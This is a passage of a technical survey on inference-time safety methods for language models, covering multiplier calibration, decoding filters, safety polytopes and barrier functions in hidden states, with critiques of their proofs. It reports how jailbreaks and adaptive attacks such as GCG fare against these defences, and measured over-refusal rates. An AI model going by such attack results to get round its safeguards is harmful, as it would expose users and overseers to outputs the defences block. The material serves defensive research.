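A developer who prefers a multiplier can at least fit it to the budget instead of guessing. Chittepu and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper on inference-time alignment. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), samples several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set and records the reward $R$ and cost $C$ of each. For a trial multiplier $\lambda$, it gives response $k$ to prompt $i$ the weight

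$$w_{ik}(\lambda)=\frac{\exp\big((R_{ik}-\lambda C_{ik})/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big((R_{ij}-\lambda C_{ij})/\beta\big)}.$$

These weights turn a sample of responses from the unmodified model into an estimate of how the best constrained policy would behave at that multiplier. The weighted average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the $\lambda$ at which this cost equals the budget. The search reuses the same responses for every trial value. Once $\lambda$ is set, any existing decoder can use $R-\lambda C$ in place of its reward.

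In the previous section's example, the harmful answer had a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, and the refusal had a reward and cost of 0. The unmodified model gave each half the time, and with $\beta=0.5$ and a budget of 0.5, the correct multiplier was about 0.77. If a calibration sample of ten responses happened to contain only three harmful ones, the search would return a multiplier of 0.56. The policy would then still give the harmful answer 44% of the time, at an average cost of 0.88.

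Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on this sampling error, and the bound shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. However, its constants grow exponentially with the range of the scores. Suppose rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the search covers multipliers up to 2, and $\beta=0.5$. Then about $10^{22}$ responses per prompt would be needed to reduce just the response-sampling part of the bound to 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that calibration converges, but the bound is too loose for a developer to use in choosing the size of a calibration set.

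According to Chittepu and colleagues, the fitted multiplier has an exact interpretation for methods that choose among complete responses, such as Best-of-N. They call it a principled heuristic for decoders that score each token, because such decoders only approximate the best policy's next-token probabilities. Even for complete responses, the exact result applies to the ideal policy that the weights describe, which Best-of-N only approximates. In the example, the ideal policy returns the harmful answer 25% of the time. Best-of-4 with the correct multiplier returns it only if all four samples are harmful, which happens 6% of the time. With any multiplier below 0.5, Best-of-4 scores the harmful answer higher and returns it 94% of the time. It can match the ideal policy's 25% only if the two answers' scores tie exactly and the tie is broken at the right rate.

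With many prompts and varied responses, such jumps may average out. In tests of Best-of-N on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, multipliers below the fitted value (0.6 for Llama) pushed average cost over the limit, while larger ones kept it within the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with Best-of-N scored best among the inference-time methods, as measured by separate reward and cost models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better overall.

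GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, hardly distinguished between Best-of-N outputs chosen with no multiplier, the fitted multiplier and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from the reward and cost models. A judge that merges the two qualities would miss a trade-off between them. But the result could also mean that the multiplier mainly improved scores from cost models and changed little that another reader would notice.

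The token-level decoders did poorly, which fits the earlier concern about scoring unfinished text. ARGS scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones, and its outputs were less helpful than those of the model with no alignment method. CD-Q, which trains a value function to predict the final reward from a partial response, was the strongest of the token-level methods.

As with Safe RLHF, the average cost can exceed the budget if harmful requests are more common in use than in calibration. As a practical precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration set many times and using one of the higher multipliers that result, though they offer no proof for this.

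### Smoothing risk over the whole sequence

Judging tokens one by one can cause needless refusals, because an alarming word may be harmless in context. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAT, a method meant for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. SEAT explores several branches of text and uses a reward signal to choose between them. A monitor smooths the risk signal over the whole sequence so that a few tokens can't trigger an over-confident refusal.

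Averaging risk scores over several tokens can prevent a needless refusal. In an answer about how to kill a frozen computer program, the tokens might have risk scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with the peak at "kill". A filter that stops at any score above 0.5 would refuse, but the average is only 0.3. Under a cost budget, by contrast, later harmless tokens can't undo an earlier cost unless discounting lets the budget grow back. This kind of smoothing can also miss real danger, since one dangerous sentence in a long, harmless answer may barely change the average.

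Tan and colleagues compared SEAT with eight other methods on four sets of attacks and two sets of neutral prompts. They report that SEAT defended better against jailbreaks and gave better answers to the neutral prompts. InferenceGuard's developers did not test it on jailbreaks and leave that to future work.

### Choosing among finished answers without access to the model

InferenceGuard needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access through an API usually don't provide. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025; published at ICML 2026) presents a method that needs only candidate answers and their scores.

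For each prompt, the method collects a handful of candidate answers and adds a safe fallback, such as a refusal. It then asks the language model whether each candidate answers the question well and whether it is potentially harmful. The logarithm of the probability of "yes", relative to "no", gives a helpfulness score and a risk score. Subtracting the fallback's scores gives each candidate's extra helpfulness $M_i$ and extra risk $\Delta_i$. The method then chooses a probability $\pi_i$ for each candidate:

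$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i M_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi_i\Delta_i\le T.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly at this size. The system then samples the answer from the resulting probabilities, or returns the fallback if the solver finds no solution. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the rule from a game in which the model must commit to a reply while the user's intentions, good or bad, are hidden from it.

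The limit $T$ applies to the average risk of a lottery over candidate answers, so a single answer can exceed it, although they call it a hard cap. In their example, a user asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. Suppose $T=2$ and there are two candidates: instructions for mixing bleach and ammonia, with an extra helpfulness of 4 and an extra risk of 5, and an experiment with vinegar and baking soda, with an extra helpfulness of 3 and an extra risk of 1. The best lottery gives the vinegar answer with probability 0.75 and the bleach answer with probability 0.25, for an average risk of 2. A filter that rejected every candidate with a risk above 2 would always give the vinegar answer.

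Nguyen and Tran-Thanh see this flexibility as an advantage because a borderline answer can remain a candidate if safer ones offset its risk. But a user receives one answer rather than the average. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also mention returning the most probable candidate instead of drawing at random, which would select the vinegar answer here. With $T=3.4$, however, the bleach answer would have a probability of 0.6, so this rule would return it every time, even though its risk is well above the limit.

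Using logarithms loosens the limit further. Suppose the model gives the fallback a 0.1% probability of being harmful and another candidate 90%. Choosing between them by coin flip has an average probability of harm of 45%, but the same average log score as a single answer with a 3% probability. A budget that allows the single answer therefore also allows the coin flip. A scorer that outputs ordinary probabilities would avoid this problem.

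If every risk score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, a lottery that satisfies the limit $T-2\varepsilon$ on the estimated scores is guaranteed to satisfy $T$ on the true ones. The factor of 2 is there because each $\Delta_i$ is a difference between two scores, and both may be wrong. With $T=2$ and errors of up to 0.3, the developer would set the limit to 1.4. The developer has to know $\varepsilon$, and a single badly misjudged answer can make it large.

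Across five models and four benchmarks, the method had the best result in 14 of 20 comparisons with other ways of ranking candidates, including two ties. One benchmark, SORRY-Bench, has 440 unsafe instructions with 16 responses each, labelled by people as complying or refusing. When LLaMA-2-7B scored the candidates, the method chose a complying response 5.1% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the best alternative. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it did so 41.5% of the time, more than any other method. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this failure to the small model's poor risk scores.

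To separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the scores, they repeated the test with Llama Guard, a dedicated safety classifier. The linear program selected safe responses for 419 of the 440 prompts. Filtering by a risk threshold and then taking the most helpful remaining response did so for at most 338. The classifier gave the additional safe responses a 10% to 50% probability of being unsafe. A threshold of 50% would have admitted these too, so the advantage must come partly from how each rule selects among the admissible responses. When all candidates had similarly low risk, as with ordinary requests, the program did no better than a threshold.

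### What each method needs, costs and promises

| Method | Access and preparation | Cost per answer | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard | Hidden states and token scores; cost model; optional trained critic | 39 to 71 seconds, against about 1 for the model alone | Almost-sure limit on each answer's cost, under the theorem's assumptions |
| LARA with Best-of-N | Complete samples; reward and cost models; calibration prompts | Generating and scoring $N$ answers | Limit on average cost over prompts like those in calibration |
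| SEAT | Control over decoding; reward and risk signals | Exploring and scoring several branches | Better defence against jailbreaks with fewer needless refusals |
| *Safety Game* | Candidate answers, a fallback and scores | Generating candidates, two questions about each, one linear program | Limit on the average risk of a lottery for each prompt, if score errors are bounded |

The table slightly simplifies the access each method needs. LARA with Best-of-N works through any interface that returns complete answers, since the reward and cost models are separate networks. The default scores in *Safety Game* require the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the method would need an external scorer if the interface returned only text.

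InferenceGuard's times were measured on Nvidia V100 GPUs with answers of at most 128 tokens. Newer hardware would be faster, but an answer of 1,000 tokens would need about 32 rounds of search instead of four. The user also has to wait for the whole answer, because the search may still drop any partial answer. Best-of-N and the linear program also make the user wait, because they compare only finished candidates.

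## Learning constraints from text and hidden states

The methods so far need a number for the harm done at each step or in each answer, but a developer may have only examples, such as answers marked safe or unsafe, or recordings of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The methods in this section use such examples to learn the boundary of a safe region, so the limit comes from the data. A learned cost model also starts from examples, but its scores count towards a budget that the developer sets.

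### From safe demonstrations to a safe set

Chen and colleagues build on a 2024 result by Lindner and colleagues about constrained MDPs with unknown costs. Suppose an observer watches two policies that are known to be safe. Their expected costs are 1 and 3 and the budget is 4, but the observer knows none of these numbers. A mixture's expected cost is the weighted average of its policies' expected costs, as in the proof of the zero duality gap, so the observer can conclude that every mixture of the two is within budget. The argument requires only that expected cost is linear in some known features of the behaviour. The mixtures form a convex shape with flat faces. This estimate of the safe set is conservative because it leaves out safe behaviour that the demonstrations don't cover.

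Chen and colleagues apply this geometry to language models, using hidden states as the features. The proof does not cover this use, because it concerns the average behaviour of policies, while they classify single texts. It would also need harm to be linear in a model's activations. To support this assumption, they cite the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

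### A polytope in hidden-state space

Their method, SaP (for "safety polytope"), encloses the safe texts with flat faces. Each face $k$ has a direction $\phi_k$ and a threshold $\xi_k$, and a text with features $f$ is inside the polytope if

$$\phi_k\cdot f\le\xi_k\quad\text{for every face }k.$$

A "concept encoder" computes the features from the activations of one layer by mapping the activations linearly to 16,384 numbers and setting the negative ones to zero. Because of this last step, the faces are flat in the features but can be bent in the original activations.

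Training needs only examples labelled safe or unsafe. It penalises a safe example unless it lies inside every face by some margin, and an unsafe example unless it lies outside one particular face by the same margin. The algorithm spreads the unsafe examples over the faces so that a few faces don't account for all of them, though many faces still stayed inactive. In the experiments with attacks, every token of an unsafe answer was labelled unsafe. The word "Just" in "Just mix them" would therefore count as an unsafe example, although it is harmless alone.

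A two-dimensional example without the encoder shows how detection and correction work. Let the two faces be

$$h_1\le 2,\qquad h_1+2h_2\le 6,$$

and let the current activation be $(1,4)$. It satisfies the first condition, but $1+2\times4=9$ exceeds the second threshold by 3, so the method detects a violation. It then looks for the closest point inside, measuring distance as the sum of the changes in each coordinate. Lowering $h_2$ by 1.5 gives $(1,\,2.5)$, which lies exactly on the second face. Lowering $h_1$ instead would require a change of 3. The model continues its calculation from the corrected activation and picks the next token. An activation that is already inside stays as it is.

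In practice, Chen and colleagues take 100 gradient steps on a loss that is the distance from the original activation plus a penalty for constraint violations. With a penalty weight of 0.25, which they used for one model, the loss in the example is lowest with no edit, because lowering $h_2$ by one unit adds 1 to the distance and reduces the penalty by only $0.25\times2=0.5$. Real features have other scales, but a penalty of this kind does not guarantee that the edited activation lies inside the polytope.

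No one assigns meanings to the faces in advance, so Chen and colleagues tested what the faces had learned using BeaverTails, a dataset of 330,000 annotated sentences in 14 categories of harm. They masked words in sentences about child abuse and measured how each face's response changed. One face reacted most to bullying, another to kidnapping and another to sexual content. Without the encoder, the faces were less specialised, and one was strongly associated with eight categories.

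The additional faces improved detection only slightly across the whole dataset. With Llama2-7B, a single face classified 81.2% of the examples correctly and the full polytope 82.2%. The additional faces helped more with defence, where attacks succeeded much less often as the number of faces rose to between 20 and 30.

### Attacks and ordinary ability

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three models with eight kinds of attack from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and with an adaptive attack that they never used for training. They trained each polytope on the three most successful kinds of HarmBench attack. To check ordinary ability, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, in which a language model rates conversations out of 10. Each cell gives the result without and with SaP:

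| Model | Success of eight attacks (mean) | Success of adaptive attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0% → 0.05% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% | 6.00 → 6.59 |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2% → 1.7% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% | 7.26 → 8.33 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% | 6.03 → 5.49 |

The steering stopped almost all the ordinary attacks but had no effect on the adaptive one on Qwen2-1.5B. On Ministral-8B, many attacked prompts led to incoherent text, which counts as a successful defence even though a developer would want a polite refusal.

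The unchanged MMLU scores may hide false alarms. In another version, the program wrote "Sorry" whenever it detected a violation, and Ministral-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged many harmless exam questions. Steering probably hid these errors because a small change to the activations often doesn't change a multiple-choice answer.

An accurate classifier is not necessarily good for steering. An ordinary neural network of similar size classified 97.3% of Llama2-7B's test examples correctly, against 91.2% for the polytope. But when the network was used to steer the model, GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters, still succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for SaP. Classification only requires placing a text on the correct side of the boundary, while steering also depends on the direction in which the score falls, which training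 on labels does not test.

### Learning written rules from good and bad behaviour

A face in a space of 16,384 features is hard to read as a rule. Chua and colleagues propose to learn constraints in natural language, such as "Do not reveal private data", through inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Their version learns a reward and several cost functions together, from good and bad demonstrations $\tau$, by maximising

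$$\sum_{\text{good }\tau}\log P(\tau)-\sum_{\text{bad }\tau}\log P(\tau)-\lambda\sum_k\big(\mathbb{E}[G_k]-d_k\big)^2.$$

The probability $P$ of a good demonstration rises with its reward, while that of a bad demonstration rises with its reward minus its costs. Assigning high costs to what happens in bad demonstrations makes them less probable, which improves the objective. $G_k$ is the current policy's accumulated cost of type $k$, and $d_k$ is the budget for that cost. Because of the square, the last term penalises a policy for staying under its budget as much as for exceeding it by the same amount, although Chua and colleagues describe the term as a penalty for violations.

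In the full proposal, a variant of CPO then trains the policy with these costs, and a CVaR objective protects against the worst violations when inputs change. A separate mapping translates written rules into cost functions.

The experiment tested only a small part of this. An agent moved through a five-by-five grid in which each state was a sentence such as "You are in room (1, 2)". It had to reach the opposite corner without entering a danger zone. A second zone appeared after 100 rounds of training. The researchers set the reward by hand and used ordinary classification to fit the constraint, a table with one probability of violation for each room and move. Every move on an unsafe route counted as a violation, including the harmless first ones, much as SaP labels every token of an unsafe answer. Training used a fixed penalty weight of 0.5 and no CVaR term, and the agent learned no written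 rule.

The researchers compared the learned constraint with no constraint and with a hand-coded one. They also repeated the test with DistilBERT, a small language model. Each cell gives the result before and after the second zone appeared:

| Agent and constraint | Reached the goal safely | Danger-zone entries per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Table, none | 16% → 19% | 1.76 → 2.59 |
| Table, learned | 21% → 23% | 0.83 → 1.52 |
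| Table, hand-coded | 21% → 21% | 1.10 → 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, none | 30% → 29% | 1.34 → 2.18 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 20% → 20% | 0 → 0 |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 90% → 90% | 0.08 → 0.04 |

The learned constraint roughly halved the table-based agent's violations at first and still reduced them after the change, though results varied widely over ten trials. The adaptation also depended on new demonstrations that already accounted for the second zone.

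DistilBERT's zero violations are weak evidence of safety, because it reached the goal in only 20% of cases, and an agent that never left the starting room would also have had no violations. With the hand-coded constraint, the same model succeeded 90% of the time with very few violations, so it was capable of solving the task safely. The experiment shows that an agent in a tiny world can learn from labelled routes which moves to avoid. Whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover a written rule from conversations remains untested.

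### Control barrier functions

SaP corrects an activation after it has left the safe region. Control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and vehicles within safe limits, also restrict how quickly a system may approach the boundary. A barrier function $b$ is positive inside the region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The controller must choose its input so that at every moment

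$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,b,\qquad\text{or, in discrete steps,}\qquad b_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha)\,b_t.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $b_t=1$, the next value must be at least 0.8. The permitted drop shrinks as $b$ approaches zero, so a system that starts inside never crosses the boundary. A system that starts outside has to move back towards the boundary.

The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes two ways of applying this to text. One is an add-on filter that removes undesirable words while the model predicts the next token, so the text stays within a limit such as a toxicity threshold. If $b$ scores the text so far, such a filter could use the discrete condition to keep only tokens after which $b$ is at least $1-\alpha$ times its previous value.

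The other approach, by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), adds one token in front of every prompt and adjusts its internal representation. The barrier is $b=\gamma-\text{toxicity}$, where a classifier scores the last token's representation and $\gamma$ is the threshold. The first token influences the last only through attention, so adjusting it changes how $b$ accelerates but not its current speed, much as a car's brake acts on its speed and only through that on its position. The filter therefore applies the condition twice:

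$$b_1=\frac{db}{dt}+\alpha(b),\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}\ge-\alpha_1(b_1).$$

If $b$ and $b_1$ both start nonnegative, they remain nonnegative. The functions $\alpha$ and $\alpha_1$ are increasing and equal zero at zero.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, object that this allows $b$ to come arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error is enough to cross the threshold. Their filter uses the same first token but keeps $b$ above a margin $\varepsilon$ and pushes it back towards a target $b_c$. At every moment it ensures that

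$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge\beta\,\frac{V(b)-V(b_c)}{|V'(b)|},\qquad V(b)=\ln\frac{b}{b-\varepsilon},$$

where $\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. With their settings of $\varepsilon=0.1$, $b_c=0.3$ and $\beta=2$, a state at $b=0.2$ must be gaining distance at a rate of at least 0.115. An ordinary barrier with $\alpha=1$ would let it lose distance at a rate of 0.2. The guarantee covers only states that satisfy the condition at the start, so a prompt that is close to the margin and not improving falls outside it.

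The mathematical model behind these two filters treats the network's depth as time, so "every moment" means every point as the representations pass through the layers. The condition does not cover the random sampling of successive tokens. The survey reports that a toxicity classifier gives a valid barrier for almost every choice of network weights, but Singh and colleagues point out that the exceptions can differ from state to state. A developer would still have to check a particular model across all the states in which it operates.

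Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with the earlier one. The typical control effort was 56 times as large with their filter. The state still entered the margin in 1.3% of runs, perhaps because the program updated the control at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. They make no claims about deployed models.

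### Barriers for each generated token

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply the idea to real models, one token at a time. They train small neural networks as barriers on labelled hidden states. If the new state $h_t$ falls outside the region, their method replaces it with $h_{t-1}+u$, where $u$ is the closest possible change to the model's own step $h_t-h_{t-1}$ that satisfies

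$$\nabla b(h_t)\cdot u+\alpha\,b(h_t)\ge 0.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the second face corresponds to $b=6-h_1-2h_2$. Suppose the state moves from $(1,2)$, where $b=1$, to $(1,4)$, where $b=-3$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the condition requires a step that raises $b$ by at least 0.03 from its value at the previous state. The closest such step ends at about $(0.19,\,2.39)$, where $b=1.03$. SaP would have stopped on the boundary. But if the previous state had also been at $b=-3$, the corrected state would be at $b=-2.97$, still well outside. The theorem therefore guarantees only a gradual return for states that start outside. It also relies on a local approximation of how hidden states change, and Tran and colleagues do not claim that it gives a strict guarantee for the text.

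The method merges several barriers into a smooth approximation of their minimum, so it needs only one correction per token. In a test with Qwen2-1.5B, 14 separately trained barriers together reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, while a single barrier reduced it to 4.7% on average.

Tran and colleagues also retrained SaP and compared the two methods on 80 harmful behaviours that the training data had not included. Each cell lists the results with no defence, with SaP and with BarrierSteer:

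| Model | Success of nine attacks (mean) | Success of adaptive attack | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0% | 70 / 67 / 53% | 74.2 / 73.7 / 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8% | 74 / 70 / 20% | 64.2 / 64.7 / 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3% | 72 / 76 / 2% | 20.9 / 20.9 / 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7% | 62 / 63 / 25% | 24.9 / 12.6 / 13.0% |

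SaP did far worse here than in its original tests and gave Llama2-7B no protection. Tran and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they report that changing SaP's steering strength did not close the gap. The region SaP learned may have fitted the original attacks more closely than it fitted harm in general. BarrierSteer did much better, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against it about half the time on Gemma-2-9B.

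Both methods roughly halved Qwen2-1.5B's score in mathematics while leaving its MMLU score unchanged, so a multiple-choice test can evidently miss damage to longer reasoning. Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 on the same model cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, up from 29%, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

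### Regions and budgets

A region constraint applies to each state separately, so it suits harm that is unacceptable at any moment. Like a fixed cap on each step, it lets small harms add up until they exceed a budget, so a budget suits harm that builds up. However, a budget can allow states outside the region. Suppose a score measures the harm in each token's state and also serves as its cost, the region includes all scores up to 1, and the budget is 4. An answer with a single score of 3 and zeros elsewhere stays within the budget but leaves the region.

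A developer can write a region constraint as a budget by assigning a cost of 1 to every step outside the region and setting the almost-sure budget to zero. Writing a budget as a region constraint requires memory of the cost so far, which the state can hold as the remaining budget $z$. Staying within the budget then means staying in the region $z\ge0$. Hidden states may reflect earlier text, but neither SaP nor BarrierSteer tracks how much harm has accumulated.

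A barrier condition on $z$ would be stricter than the budget alone. Without discounting, $z_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha)z_t$ lets the agent spend at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining budget at each step. With $z=10$ and $\alpha=0.2$, it could spend 2, then 1.6, then 1.28, and would never use up the budget. The condition would forbid a cost of 3 at the first step, although the budget could cover it. Setting $\alpha=1$ recovers the Sauté RL rule, which lets the agent spend everything at once.

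## Whether a guarantee proved on hidden states holds for tokens

SaP and BarrierSteer constrain hidden states, but neither has a proof about the text the model writes. InferenceGuard limits the safety cost of the text, but its critic takes hidden states as input. Ji and colleagues therefore ask whether a policy that works from hidden states can be optimal, and whether safety constraints that hold for hidden states also hold for tokens. They answer yes to both and claim to be the first to establish almost-sure safety in the token space this way. Both answers depend on how much of the text the hidden states preserve.

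### The latent map and the two theorems

The latent map $\phi$ takes a text prefix to the hidden states that stand in for it. In InferenceGuard, $\phi(s_t)=(h_t,o_t)$, which is the key-value cache plus the last layer's hidden states. The remaining budget $z$ stays as it is. Definition 4.1 of the paper states that there are a latent map, a latent cost $\bar C_n$ and a latent transition rule $\bar P$ for which

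$$\bar C_n(\phi(s),z,y)=\tilde C_n(s,z,y),\qquad \bar P\big(\phi(s'),z'\mid\phi(s),z,y\big)=P\big(s',z'\mid s,z,y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the next token, $s'$ is the new text, $z'$ is the new remaining budget, and $\tilde C_n$ is the task cost with the penalty $n$ for exceeding the budget.

This is an assumption, although it is stated as a definition, and the transfer from hidden states to tokens depends on it. If two texts have the same hidden states, then by the cost equation any next token must have the same task cost after both. By the transition equation, the token must also lead to the same remaining budget, so its safety cost must be the same.

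Taken literally, the transition equation is even stricter, because it can hold only if no two answers share hidden states. Adding a token to a text leads to one new text with probability 1 and every other text with probability 0. If the new text had the same hidden states as another text, the left-hand side would have to be both 1 and 0. Theories of abstraction usually add up the probabilities of all the texts that share a latent state, which allows a map to merge texts as long as they behave alike.

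Theorem 1 also makes the boundedness and continuity assumptions of Sauté RL, applied to the hidden states. It has three parts, the first two of which carry over results from Sauté RL:

1. For any finite penalty, the best achievable value $\bar V_n^*$ satisfies a Bellman equation in the latent space, and an optimal policy needs only the hidden states and the remaining budget.
2. As the penalty grows, $\bar V_n^*$ rises towards $\bar V_\infty^*$, the optimal value with an infinite penalty.
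3. The optimal latent policy is also optimal for the original text when it receives $\phi(s)$ as its input.

The proof of the Bellman equation starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly applies the equation's right-hand side. After $k$ rounds, each value is the lowest achievable cost over $k$ steps. Because costs are never negative, these values rise with $k$, and their limit satisfies the equation. The vocabulary is finite, so some token always achieves the minimum. A similar argument about rising values proves the second part, as it did for Sauté RL.

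For the third part, imagine running a latent policy $\bar\pi$ on real text by computing the hidden states at every step. Definition 4.1 allows each cost and each transition to be swapped for its latent counterpart, which gives

$$V_n\big(\bar\pi(\phi(\cdot)),s,z\big)=\bar V_n\big(\bar\pi,\phi(s),z\big).$$

The policy has the same value in both spaces, so the best latent policy is also the best policy for text among those that see the text only through $\phi$. Theorem 1 states that the policy is optimal in the token space without restriction, but a remark at the end of the proof limits the comparison to policies of this kind. The unrestricted result holds for a finite penalty, because under Definition 4.1 the function $\bar V_n^*(\phi(s),z)$ also satisfies the Bellman equation for text. With a discount factor below 1 and bounded costs, that equation has only one bounded solution, so no policy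 that reads the text directly can do better.

Theorem 2 is the safety theorem of Sootla and colleagues applied to text. The proof is the same and doesn't use the latent map. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget makes the expected cost infinite, whether a policy chooses its tokens from hidden states, from raw text or at random. The latent map matters only for finding a policy with finite cost. "Almost surely" in the theorem means with a probability of exactly one, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a probability "approaching one".

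### How much the latent map compresses

Alpaca-7B has 32 layers, each of which stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each for every token, so the key-value cache grows by 262,144 numbers per token, although 15 bits are enough to identify a token in a vocabulary of 32,000. Ji and colleagues call the critic's inputs "relatively low-dimensional". That may be true of $o_t$, but the cache holds more than 33 million numbers after 128 tokens.

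The cache also contains a nearly direct copy of the text. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. Anyone with the cache could therefore recover the text by comparing each first-layer entry with the entries that every token in the vocabulary would produce at that position, unless two tokens produced the same entry.

With the full cache, Definition 4.1 is therefore easy to satisfy. The latent cost can be defined by a program that recovers the text and calculates the ordinary cost, and the latent transition rule can work the same way. The latent MDP is then the token-level MDP with a longer representation of each state, so the guarantee transfers from hidden states to tokens, but the latent MDP is no easier to solve.

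The actual compression happens in the critic's layers, before it makes a prediction, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover those layers. To prove the guarantee for the compressed representation, a developer would have to show that any two texts with the same representation have the same future costs.

### The penalty when the budget is used up exactly

In the February 2025 version of the paper, the agent incurs the penalty when $z\le0$, whereas in Sauté RL it does so only when $z<0$. Including $z=0$ appears to break the assumption of lower semi-continuity, under which the cost may jump up but not down as the state moves away from a point.

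If the task cost is 2 and the penalty is 100, the printed rule gives a cost of 2 at $z=0.1$, $0.01$ and $0.001$, but 100 at $z=0$. The limit as $z$ approaches 0 is below the value at $z=0$, so the condition fails. The Sauté RL rule gives a cost of 2 at $z=0$, and the cost is never lower nearby, so the condition holds.

For a robot that can choose any speed, the printed rule could leave no best action, as in the earlier example of a strict speed limit. The rule has little effect on the theorem for text, because a finite vocabulary always has a best next token and the Bellman equation for a finite penalty holds even if the cost jumps. With a maximum answer length, a proof could also avoid the problem by treating the finitely many texts as separate points.

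The printed rule also penalises a total cost of exactly $d$, which the constraint allows. If the cost model counts harmful statements and the budget is 10, an answer with exactly 10 of them satisfies the constraint but still incurs the penalty. The resulting policy is safe but may not be the best safe policy, contrary to Theorem 2. With a budget of zero, $z$ starts at zero, so even a refusal would incur the penalty. Ji and colleagues introduce the rule to enforce $z\ge0$, so the printed inequality may be a slip. Adopting the Sauté RL rule would solve both problems.

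### A latent map that loses information

Suppose a developer replaces the full cache with a short summary. Two partial answers each explain how to clean a bathroom with two products. The products in one answer irritate the eyes when combined, and those in the other produce a toxic gas. The summary records the topic and the last few words but omits the product names, so both answers have the same latent state.

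Each answer has cost 4 so far. With a budget of 10 and no discounting, both have a remaining budget of 6. The model now considers adding "then pour them into the same bucket" (the numbers are invented):

| | Irritating products | Toxic products |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state | Same | Same |
| Remaining budget before | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of the continuation | 4 | 8 |
| Total cost | 8 | 12 |

Suppose two texts have the same latent state and remaining budget, but a continuation fits the budget for only one of them. A policy whose only inputs are the latent state and the remaining budget must treat both texts alike, so it either exceeds the budget in one case or gives up an acceptable answer in the other. A policy that also takes the text as input can write the continuation when it fits the budget and avoid it otherwise, so the best latent policy is not the best policy for text.

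The latent policy could still be safe if it always planned for the worse case, but a network trained on examples usually predicts an average. If both cases were equally common in its training data, it would predict a cost of 6 for the continuation and a total of 10, which is within budget.

Definition 4.1 rules this example out, because the same latent state, remaining budget and token lead to a new remaining budget of 2 in one case and −2 in the other. A program that scores the actual text would detect the −2, but only after the model had written the sentence.

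### How errors in a latent model add up

A map that merges states only if they have the same costs and transitions is an MDP homomorphism, and the grouping it creates is a bisimulation. The map in Definition 4.1 is of this type and leaves the actions unchanged. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for planning in an abstract MDP, with a given set of skills, to produce a policy with as good an expected value as planning in the real MDP. Its method aims to learn such an abstraction.

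A language model's hidden states, by contrast, come from training the model to predict the next token. Ji and colleagues justify their choice with earlier work that treats $h_t$ and $o_t$ as sufficient for predicting which tokens the model will generate. That doesn't make them sufficient for predicting how a separate cost model will score the text. A summary that keeps only what affects the next token may lose something that makes the text harmful.

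A developer might hope that an almost correct latent model gives an almost correct guarantee. The theory of approximate information states studies summaries of the past that predict costs and the next summary with a small error. Suppose that the latent cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the true cost for every state and action, and that the probability of any set of next latent states and remaining budgets differs by at most $\delta$ between the latent and true processes. Costs lie between 0 and the penalty $n$, so values lie between 0 and $n/(1-\gamma)$.

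Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between a latent policy's predicted value and its true value. Comparing the two Bellman equations for this policy gives

$$\Delta\le\varepsilon+\gamma\Delta+\gamma\,\delta\,\frac{n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the error in the current cost. The second is the error in the value of the next state, which is at most $\Delta$ again. The third is the effect of predicting the wrong next state, which happens with a probability of at most $\delta$ and changes the value by at most $n/(1-\gamma)$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

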